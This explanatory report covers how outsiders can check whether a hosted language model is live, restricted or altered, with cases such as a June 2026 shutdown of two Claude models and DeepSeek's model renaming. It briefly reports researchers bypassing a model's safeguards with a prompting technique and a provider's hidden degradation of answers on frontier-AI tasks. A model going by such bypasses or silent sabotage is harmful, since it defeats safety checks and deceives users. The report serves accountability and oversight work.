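# Verifying from outside whether an AI model is live, restricted or altered

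## What it means for a model to be live, restricted or altered

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable models on machines they control and sell access over the internet, so customers see the answers but not the model itself. When a company says that it has released a model, withdrawn it, kept it for certain customers or left it unchanged, outsiders mostly have to take its word for it. Some journalists, researchers and regulators try to check these claims using the answers and error messages they receive, the company's published records and, where the law allows, its internal records.

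Words such as "available" and "unchanged" are too vague for verifying a model's status from outside. A company can change the answers a great deal without changing the model or the model's name, because many other components help turn a question into an answer.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a programmer wants a model to summarise a contract. Her software sends the text to an endpoint, an internet address that takes requests for a named model. The provider's API (application programming interface) is the set of rules for writing these requests and reading the replies. Much the same happens when a person types into an app such as ChatGPT, but the app writes the request and picks most of the settings.

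The provider can change the result at the first step by changing which model the name refers to. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists at least four updates to the model behind the alias chat-latest between June and November 2026. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot.

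The request then goes to a router, software that decides which machines and which model will handle it. The router can send the request to a different model from the one the customer named, which is called a fallback. OpenAI did this to some users of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex after automated checks flagged their activity as a possible cybersecurity risk. In a notice in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company said it planned to add notifications, so at that point not every affected user was being notified.

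The provider or the app then usually puts a system prompt in front of the user's text. It contains standing instructions on things such as tone, length and forbidden topics, and the user rarely sees it.

Software now splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model. The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which the software uses to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Some APIs return the logarithm of this probability, called the log probability or logprob; a token with probability 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69. The sampling software picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token,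 and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. The provider sets the default temperature and can change it.

The arithmetic behind a model's answers can also vary. A provider can save money by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, called quantization, which shifts the probabilities slightly. Chips and inference software also differ in small ways. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that some of these conditions depend on how busy the service is, so an endpoint can vary even at temperature zero. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran 100 prompts with the random draw switched off and compared the answers from several API services with those from their own copies of two open models. The outputs never matched exactly. Mistakes can also change a model's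 answers. InfoQ (2025) reported that three separate bugs in infrastructure, routing and compilation had degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025.

Safety classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests or answers, may block the exchange or cut it short. An answer that gets through comes back with a model name that the provider's own software filled in. OpenAI has also offered a field named system_fingerprint, a code for the configuration behind the name, and advises developers to watch it for changes.

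The serving stack is everything between the user and the weights. Anthropic promises customers that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but warns that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic may change. It says that if a stable model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

### Defining status

A model's deployment status has five parts: which model the provider serves, through which channel, to whom, under which restrictions, and at what time. For example, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, in May 2026 the company was offering Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme, to invited users only, for defensive cybersecurity work. Whether the model was available therefore depended on who the user was.

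A model is *live* for a group of users on a given channel at a given time if a request from that group through that channel gets an answer computed with that model's weights. An answer that carries the model's name but was computed with other weights does not count. A model is off everywhere if it is not live for any group on any channel.

A provider *restricts* a live model for a group when it limits the group's access to the model or what the model will do for its members. The limit can come from account rules, a classifier or the model's training. Two customers can face different limits under the same model name. OpenAI warned that its monitors for suspicious cyber activity might affect security professionals doing legitimate work, and let users regain access by verifying their identity. A restriction is hidden if the provider does not tell the affected user when it applies.

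Answers are random, so two different replies to one question don't show that a model has been *altered*. The comparison has to be between distributions of answers. Let P<sub>t</sub>(y | x) be the probability that an endpoint gives answer y to prompt x at time t. The provider has altered the service between times 1 and 2 if P<sub>1</sub>(y | x) and P<sub>2</sub>(y | x) differ for some prompt x while the customer's settings stay the same. Leshin and colleagues define an endpoint's stability in nearly the same way, over a fixed set of prompts. The change may be in the weights or in the serving stack, and a company that says "we have not changed the model" may mean only the weights.

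Taken literally, this definition would count almost every model as altered, because hardware and load constantly cause small shifts. A tester therefore has to decide how large a shift matters.

### Hard cases

A new system prompt can alter a model without changing its weights. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that one evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and that the company removed the instruction on 20 April. For those four days the same model was altered in Claude Code but not in the API, so the definition should include the channel. Prompt changes can have far worse effects. In July 2025 a code update fed outdated instructions to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and was live for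 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Claude Code also provides a subtler case. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered its default reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. This changed the service for everyone who had kept the default, but users who had chosen a level themselves should have noticed no difference. Anthropic announced the change in the product.

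Quantization is harder to classify because it changes the stored numbers themselves. That makes it an alteration of the weights by the definition above, yet the change may be too small for any customer to notice. Cai and colleagues gave MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and to a version quantized to 8 bits. The scores were 78.17 and 77.84. Text classifiers that they trained to tell original models from quantized ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A more sensitive method can detect the change. When Leshin and colleagues switched a smaller model from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, their monitor caught it at the next check. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of services that resell access to many models, treats quantization as "the one borderline same-family cheat". Whether it is a cheat depends on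 what the provider promised. A provider that advertised 16-bit weights and serves 8-bit ones has broken its promise, while one that promised only a model's name could argue that it has not cheated.

A model that only the company's staff can still use is off on the public channels but live inside the company. OpenAI also tells developers that some of them may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. So a company's statement that it has shut down a model can be true only of the channels that ordinary customers can try. What staff see is also weak evidence of what the public gets. When Claude Code's quality slipped, many Anthropic employees were using a different build from the public one, and the company has since promised to move more of them to the public build.

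When a provider points an alias at a new snapshot, no weights change, but the endpoint is altered for everyone who uses the alias. The old model may still be live under another name. Customers should expect this kind of redirection from a name like chat-latest. They have less reason to expect it from a name that contains a date, though it has happened there too. When Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the earlier version, 03-25, now pointed to the new one, 05-06. Software that requested the March model then got answers from the May model. Google later redirected the May name as well. In the forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that output under that name had become worse and asked whether Google had silently redirected it. A reply confirmed that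 the name now led to gemini-2.5-pro. In a 2026 guide, Google says its stable models "usually don't change".

### Who is looking, and what each can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access that outsiders can have. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs to the system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some inner information, such as sampling probabilities, and white-box access covers the whole system, including its weights. Outside-the-box access means information about how the company developed and deployed the system.

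An ordinary user has the most limited form of black-box access. The app adds a system prompt the user cannot read and fixes settings the user cannot change. The user can notice that answers have got worse, but has almost no way to tell whether the cause is a new model, a new prompt or bad luck.

A paying API customer can keep the settings fixed, send one prompt a thousand times and count how often each answer appears. Some customers also get logprobs, which are far more sensitive to small changes than text. This access has always varied: according to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic's returned none. Access has since narrowed, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without logprobs and without letting customers set the temperature.

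A researcher who has reference weights, meaning a trusted copy of the model, can run it on the test prompts, record its answers as a reference distribution, and compare an API's answers with them. This method suits models whose developers publish the weights. With a closed model, an outsider can at best compare today's answers with earlier ones, which can reveal a change but not which model the API served originally.

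A regulator with legal powers can ask for evidence that queries cannot produce, such as deployment logs, configuration records and staff testimony. It might also get what *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) lists as de facto white-box access, where the evaluator can run any test on the system but cannot copy the weights. Queries remain useful even with these records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. The paper also describes the results of such audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice, which is true only if the company serves the auditor the same system it serves everyone else.

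### Showing presence and showing absence

An outsider needs one authenticated answer to show that a model is live somewhere. An answer is authenticated if there is good evidence that it came from that model's weights. A reply to a request for Gemini 03-25 would not have been enough. Showing that a model is off everywhere would require ruling out every channel, every group of users and every moment in the period, which no number of failed requests can do because some channels are closed to outsiders.

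Requests also fail for many reasons unrelated to a shutdown. An OpenAI customer can get an error because traffic rose too quickly, the servers are overloaded, the account has reached its spending limit or a cybersecurity check has suspended access. Some models are available only to organisations that OpenAI has approved. In *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), the status page for an October 2026 incident, OpenAI cautions that availability may vary with the customer's subscription tier, the model and the API features in use.

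Failed requests can support narrower claims. If a hundred customers in good standing all get an error for one model while their requests for other models succeed, the model is very probably off for customers like them, on that channel, at that time. But no number of failed requests can confirm a company's claim that it has switched a model off completely, although a single answer from the model would disprove it.

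Tests for alteration are similarly lopsided. A tester can show that two sets of answers differ, but finding no difference does not prove that there is none, because the test may have been too weak to detect it.

### What a statistical test can promise

A coin example shows the difference between a weak test and a strong one. The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing is amiss, here that the coin is fair. Suppose a tester tosses the coin 100 times and calls it biased if she gets at least 61 heads or at most 39. A fair coin will give one of these results by luck about 3.5% of the time, which is the test's false alarm rate. If the coin really comes up heads 60% of the time, the test will detect the bias in about 46% of attempts. This is the test's power against a bias of that size. Against a coin that comes up heads 70% of the time, the power is about 98%.

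More tosses give the test more power. With 1,000 tosses, and limits of 532 and 468 heads, the false alarm rate is still under 5%, and the test will catch the 60% coin almost every time. Testers often also report a p-value, which is the chance that a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as the one they got, not the chance that the coin is fair. For 61 heads in 100 tosses, the p-value is 0.035.

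Cai and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that a provider's answers follow the same distribution as those of the model it advertises. They accepted a false alarm rate of 5%, so a tester who checks twenty honest providers should expect to accuse one of them wrongly. When they applied a model equality test, which compares two sets of outputs, to smaller models and their quantized versions, its power (the chance of detecting a real difference) stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. With power that close to the false alarm rate, the test flags dishonest providers about as often as honest ones, so a pass is almost no evidence that a provider is honest.

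An alarm also doesn't show what caused the change. In December 2025, the monitor that Leshin and colleagues built flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts other developers' models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

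## Checking whether a model is available

The quickest way to find out whether a model is live is to send it a request, but the response can be hard to interpret. A live model can return an error, and a model name can keep working after the provider has replaced the model behind it, as Google's customers found with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Asking the provider

Many APIs offer a list of models that software can request. According to *Lists Models*, a reference page from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the company's list covers the models currently available. The page's example has two entries, deepseek-flash and deepseek-v4-pro. DeepSeek also accepts at least two older names that the example leaves out, so a name can be missing from a list and still work. An app or reseller may also keep its own copy of the list and go on showing a model after the provider has removed it. Providers can show different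 lists to different accounts. Still, a list is easy to collect every hour, and a change in it is a good reason to start sending real requests.

The test request should be short and dull, because a safety classifier may divert anything that looks risky. For example, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the company notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that its newest classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. A tester who checks for Fable 5 with a programming question may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8.

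It helps to send the same prompt to another of the provider's models at the same time. If both requests fail, the cause is probably the account, the connection or the whole service.

A failed request usually returns a numerical code. By web convention, 401 and 403 indicate a problem with the user's credentials or permissions, 404 means the server did not find what the user asked for, 429 means too many requests, and 503 means the service temporarily cannot handle the request. But the provider chooses which code to send, and may use the same one for a model that does not exist and a model the account is not allowed to use.

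An accurate error code can still mislead. On the evening of 11 June 2026, China time, requests for Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, began to fail with code 503. APIYI's *claude-fable-5 · AWS Bedrock 503 after 9 PM tonight* (2026), a notice from a company that resells model access, attributed the errors to a fault at Amazon and reported that Amazon staff had confirmed this. About 32 hours after the errors began, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew the model altogether. Someone who tested only Bedrock during those two days could easily have dated the withdrawal a day too early.

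A model name in a successful response that differs from the one the customer requested is good evidence of an alias or a fallback, since the provider has little reason to invent it. A matching name is much weaker evidence that the requested model answered, because the provider's software may copy the name from the request. Identifying the model that wrote an answer takes other methods. A model that answers may also still be restricted, as Fable 5 was in its first days, when it had hidden restrictions.

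### Other accounts, places and platforms

Providers often release a model in stages, so one customer's failed request may only mean that the model has not reached that customer yet. When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the announcement listed only two regions (groups of data centres that customers select), Northern Virginia and Stockholm (Channy, 2026). A customer who sent a Bedrock request to Tokyo that day would have got an error, even though Fable 5 was already available in Asia through a separate service, the Claude Platform on AWS.

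The type of account also matters. When Fable 5 came back in July after the suspension, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it during the first week, and after that they had to buy credits. Two people on the same plan in the same city could get different results at the same time because one had used up the allowance.

A careful tester tries old and new accounts, personal and business accounts, and several countries. Connecting through a server abroad changes only the user's apparent location, and the provider may also check the billing address, the phone number or the organisation's registration. It is therefore better to have a local volunteer run the test from an ordinary account.

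Each cloud company that sells a model can turn off access independently, so the tester has to check each one separately. If the developer has published the weights, there is no limit to how many hosts could offer the model. NVIDIA (2026) began offering the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own site on 24 August, eleven days after the weights came out. If DeepSeek closed its own API, that would not turn off the model on NVIDIA's site.

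Outside platforms can also reveal a model before its developer has clearly announced it. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, Willison (2026) linked to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, because DeepSeek had no obvious announcement page for the new version. The post is dated 12 August, while DeepSeek's own record gives 13 August. The gap may only reflect time zones, but anyone watching only DeepSeek's announcements would have found the model later than Willison did.

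### Status pages and old documentation

A status page that shows no faults is poor evidence that a model is working, because someone has to decide to post each fault. Amazon's health dashboard still had no entry about the Bedrock errors when APIYI published its notice, more than three hours after the errors began. A posted fault is stronger evidence that something is wrong, because the company has little to gain by making one up.

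Documentation mostly records plans. AWS's reference page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, lists its launch date as 9 June 2026 and its end of life as no sooner than 9 June 2027. Amazon's customers lost access three days after launch. The end-of-life commitment applied to planned retirement and did not protect them against a government order.

Old copies of documentation are also useful because companies overwrite their pages. An early copy of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* has a footnote saying that two names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, pointed to two modes of the model V4 Flash, and that the company would drop both names on 24 July 2026. A customer who wants to know which model answered as deepseek-chat in June can look it up in that copy, though it proves only what DeepSeek told customers at the time, not what its servers did. The best record combines a timestamped copy of the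 page with a timestamped raw response to a request.

### How many failures are enough

If a tester sends *n* requests and all of them fail, the tester can estimate an upper limit on *p*, the share of requests that would succeed. If the requests are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives a limit of *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

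If *n* independent requests all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred failures give a limit of 3%, and 300 give 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, 300 requests would all fail less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 failures, and no number of failures lowers it to zero.

The main problem is that requests are often not independent. Access usually depends on the account, so 300 requests from ten accounts are closer to ten independent tries than to 300. With ten tries, the limit is about 26%. (The shortcut 3/*n* gives 30% because it is rough for small numbers.) Similarly, 300 requests sent within one minute may all hit the same outage.

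The limit also applies only to the kinds of accounts and places the tester sampled. If a provider is testing a model on a random 1% of its customers, 300 randomly chosen accounts have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the provider has given access only to fifty chosen companies, 300 ordinary accounts will all fail to reach the model, and the test won't show whether those companies can.

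### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The best-documented withdrawal so far shows how these checks work together. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic says they share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

Amazon researchers then found a prompting technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in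 real time, and suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the technique.

Outsiders had evidence of the order from sources other than Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cited a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quoted a public post by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the government's work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model before its return. Anthropic is the only source for the time the order arrived, 5:21 pm Eastern.

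The evidence that access ended is strongest for Amazon. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), an outage-tracking site's copy of an AWS status notice, records that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", and that other models were unaffected. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same statement, so the two count as one source. It is a good source because Amazon itself controlled access to Bedrock. But the labels on IsDown's copy were for a "minor" outage in Northern Virginia, so a program that read only the labels would have missed a worldwide withdrawal.

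There is less evidence for other platforms. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Foundry and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot lost the model at the same time as Amazon's services. This is a single article from a small publication, and no notice from Microsoft or GitHub backs it up. The evidence for Google Cloud is indirect. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to "re-enable access" on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry, which implies that access had stopped on all three. Dating the shutdown on Google's or Microsoft's platform would require the platform's own notice or a customer's saved error messages.

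The State of AI also reported that running sessions failed while new requests "quietly fell back". If that is right, some customers who asked for Fable 5 during the suspension got an answer from something else, and a check that counted any answer as a success would have reported the model as live.

Any American customer with an account in good standing could tell a complete shutdown from one that affected only foreigners by sending a request. If Anthropic had applied the order more narrowly, tests from several countries would have been a poor way to detect it, because the order depended on nationality and an internet address gives only a rough location. The order covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. Testers would have needed volunteers whose citizenship was known to both them and Anthropic.

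Mythos 5 was much harder to check, because almost nobody outside Project Glasswing had ever had access. An ordinary customer's request for it would have failed both on 10 June, when the model was live, and on 14 June, when Anthropic said it was off. The Glasswing partners could have tested it, and their testimony would be the best outside evidence. The government approved a partial return on 26 June, and by 30 June Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations. For up to five days, the model underlying both products may have been answering requests from those organisations while the public could not use Fable 5, and requests from public accounts could not have revealed this.

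Outsiders are even less able to test whether Anthropic's staff had access. The order required the company to cut off its foreign employees, but nobody outside can send a request as one of them, and Anthropic did not describe in its post how it carried out this part of the order. Some use of the model probably continued. During the suspension, Anthropic trained the new classifier and found that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. None of this proves that Fable 5 was running, because engineers can run a classifier on stored text, but a full test of the safeguards would normally need the model itself. Such use may not have violated the order, which did not cover American citizens. To find out who had access, an investigator would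 need login records or testimony from employees.

Fable 5's return was easier to confirm. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a developer's report from 1 July, found that the model was working on Bedrock again. Anthropic had promised only to restore the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", so the outside test gave a more exact date than the company's statement. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, reported the same day that access was global and that Mythos 5 remained closed to the public, but the article relied on Anthropic's announcement, so it adds little independent confirmation. Amazon still included Fable 5 in its list of Claude models on Bedrock, updated on 7 October.

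To test whether the restored model has the same weights as the one Anthropic withdrew, an outsider would need answers saved between 9 and 12 June.

### Old names at DeepSeek

In September 2026 DeepSeek nearly started answering requests for a prominent model, V4 Pro, with a different one. According to *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company announced on 9 September that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, a newer and cheaper model, until V4.1 Pro was ready. On 10 September it postponed the change to noon Beijing time on the 14th. On 11 September it dropped the plan, citing user demand, and said that V4 Pro would stay in service at the same price.

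Reading only part of the record on DeepSeek's plan to discontinue v4 Pro can mislead. A customer, lionkor (2026), posted the company's email about the plan online in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, and TechNode (2026) reported the plan as settled. Both were accurate for about a day. DeepSeek's launch announcement (2026) still includes the abandoned plan to send all requests for deepseek-v4-pro to V4.1 Flash from 14 September. The correction is in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), under an entry for 10 September. IT之家 dated the reversal to the 11th, so DeepSeek seems to have added the correction to an existing entry without marking the edit. A copy saved on the 10th would show whether it did.

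DeepSeek did retire V4 Flash, along with an experimental version that could process images. According to the change log, the company "temporarily" routes the old names, deepseek-v4-flash and deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp, to V4.1 Flash so that customers' software keeps working. A tester who requests deepseek-v4-flash will get a fluent answer and may conclude that V4 Flash is live on DeepSeek's API, even though the company has publicly stated that it is not. DeepSeek also upgraded V4.1 Flash on 17 October, so software that still uses the old name has probably had its model replaced twice without any change to its code.

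In the other case, V4 Pro, customers can look for signs of a secret switch without statistics. IT之家's price table lists a million off-peak output tokens at 13.5 yuan for V4 Pro and 4 yuan for V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek would have charged the lower price under the abandoned plan, so a sudden drop in the bill would have suggested that the switch had gone ahead. An unchanged bill is only weak reassurance, because a provider that hid the switch could keep charging the old price. Customers can also send a photograph to the V4 Pro endpoint. V4.1 Flash accepts images and V4 Pro does not, so a correct description would almost certainly mean that another model was answering. A rejected photograph would prove little, since DeepSeek's software may reject images based on the model name before any model receives them.

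Even the genuine V4 Pro changed during the year. On 13 August DeepSeek replaced the April preview with a finished version and kept the name deepseek-v4-pro. According to the change log's entries, the older name deepseek-chat pointed to eleven successive versions between May 2024 and April 2026. A saved answer under one of these names is therefore useful evidence only if it has a date. Willison noted in August that the weights of the April V4 Pro and the July V4 Flash were both available to download, so anyone with enough hardware can still run models that DeepSeek has stopped serving.

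## Checking whether a restriction is in force

Some restrictions on a live model are obvious when encountered, but others leave almost no trace, so a tester should first work out what a particular limit would look like from outside.

### Four kinds of restriction

Limits on who can use a model are the easiest to observe, because a customer outside the permitted group gets an error or an application form. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. A rejected applicant can tell that the limit exists, but can't tell who else was given access.

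The notice that comes with an announced refusal or fallback depends on the channel. Anthropic (2026) explains in its system card for Fable 5 that its apps automatically fall back to Opus, while the Messages API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. A tester who counted only fallbacks on the API might find none and wrongly conclude that the safeguard was off.

A tester can find this kind of limit quickly through ordinary use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. If 5% of sessions involve a fallback, a tester needs 59 random sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one.

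Announced limits also change. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, by the company's figure, biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85%. Flagged requests now went to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back. An outsider could roughly check the 85% figure by asking the same harmless biology questions before and after the change, but someone who started testing in August would have no earlier results to compare. A drop from 40 fallbacks per 100 questions in July to 6 in August would match the figure. The result could also differ even if the figure is accurate, because it covers real traffic and not the tester's list.

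A provider can apply a hidden limit when the model answers, using software that detects a topic and weakens the reply. The user still gets a fluent reply under the expected model name, so the only outside evidence of the limit is the quality of the reply.

Limits trained into the weights are even harder to identify. The company teaches the model during training to avoid a topic or handle it in a certain way, so every copy of the weights carries the limit. A tester can measure that the model does badly on a topic, but usually can't tell a deliberate limit from a gap in ability. Mowshowitz, a blogger, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users cannot see, and that the companies often don't fully understand what their own training has inhibited.

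Testers can sometimes tell whether a restriction comes from a model's weights or its serving stack. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so if one helps with a task and the other reliably does not, the cause is probably in the serving stack. This comparison requires access to both models, which few people have.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic itself disclosed the best-documented hidden limit, in the 319-page system card released with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* places the disclosure on page 13. Anthropic had decided to make Fable 5 less effective at "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for spreading training over many machines, and the design of machine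 learning chips.

Unlike Fable 5's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, these limits would not notify the user, and the request would stay with Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original wording, which gives three examples of how the limits might work:

- Prompt modification changes or adds to the user's text before the model processes it.
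- A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, trains a small number of weights, often as an add-on that engineers can switch on when they want it, and leaves the rest of the model alone.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The passage did not state how much quality would drop.

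The company set a limit because it was concerned that Fable 5 might speed up other developers, whose models could be just as risky and have weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in full, Anthropic explained why it hid the limit. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and the company could launch it quickly with very few false positives. Mowshowitz explains that determined evaders can learn from every visible block which requests trigger the classifier, so the company has to compensate by blocking many more requests, including harmless ones.

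Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the disclosure "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) felt that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the border between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry. A researcher near that border could not have known whether Anthropic's classifier would treat her work as frontier development.

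Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic was entitled to restrict its rivals, made the most damaging objection to the secrecy. He argues that a narrow hidden limit does little harm only if everyone else trusts that it is narrow. If people worry about sabotage in 3% of their requests, that is much worse than openly sending 0.3% of requests to a weaker model. The critics were right about this, at least for verification, because users can count visible fallbacks and complain about mistaken ones but cannot rule out a hidden limit.

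Anthropic backtracked within 48 hours. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported the reversal early on 11 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement to Wired in which the company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The restriction stayed, and Anthropic warned that it would catch more harmless requests than before.

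Outsiders had little time to check the change. Anthropic promised to start rolling it out that week, and on 12 June it suspended the model under the US government's order. Comparing answers from before and after the change would not have measured the hidden limit anyway. Flagged requests were answered by a weakened Fable 5 before the change, and were answered by Opus 4.8 or refused afterwards. The public could not see at either time what an unrestricted Fable 5 would have done with the same requests.

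Nothing suggests that an outside test would have found the limit if Anthropic had not disclosed it. The Next Web (2026) reported a complaint from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference (running trained models on graphics chips). The cause might have been the hidden limit or ordinary bad answers, and without a notice from Anthropic, SemiAnalysis could not tell which. A commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out that Anthropic could easily have left the limit out of the card. The commenter thought the danger for a company that did so would be that some of its own staff would object and might go public.

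### Two versions of one document

Anthropic also edited its *System Card* (2026), which still has 9 June on its cover but now opens with a changelog dated 11 June. According to the changelog, the company rewrote its description of the safeguards for frontier development and removed a footnote about the earlier version. The changelog does not reprint the old text. Copies from before and after the edit therefore have the same cover date but contradict each other on whether Anthropic tells users about the limit.

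This has already caused confusion. On 27 November, more than five months after the reversal, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* reported the hidden limits as current and cited the June card as its source. The Next Web's 12 June article mixed up the two policies. It said classifiers "quietly" sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but the original hidden limits involved no fallback, and the fallbacks came with a notice. Readers can easily catch both mistakes if they have a dated copy of each version.

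Newer models require the same care. Anthropic's 9 November announcement of Fable 5.2 discloses strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, which limit the model's use for research in those fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, mainly in those two areas. These descriptions don't settle whether the limit on frontier AI development still applies in version 5.2, because it would not appear in a list of differences if Anthropic applied it to both models. The June card can't settle this either, because it describes Fable 5.

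### Why random requests miss a rare limit

A tester sending ordinary requests to Fable 5 would have needed about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of hitting its hidden limit at least once. This figure comes from the rule of three, which puts the number of random requests needed at about 3/*p*, where *p* is the share of requests the limit affects. Anthropic estimated that share at 0.03%, or 0.0003.

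Even that is optimistic, because "random" means drawn from all of Anthropic's traffic, which no outsider can sample. The limit was also concentrated in a few organisations, so a tester who recruited organisations at random would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including an affected one. The limit might have been common within affected organisations, though. If they sent an average amount of traffic, it would have affected at least 30% of their requests, since 0.03% is 30% of 0.1%.

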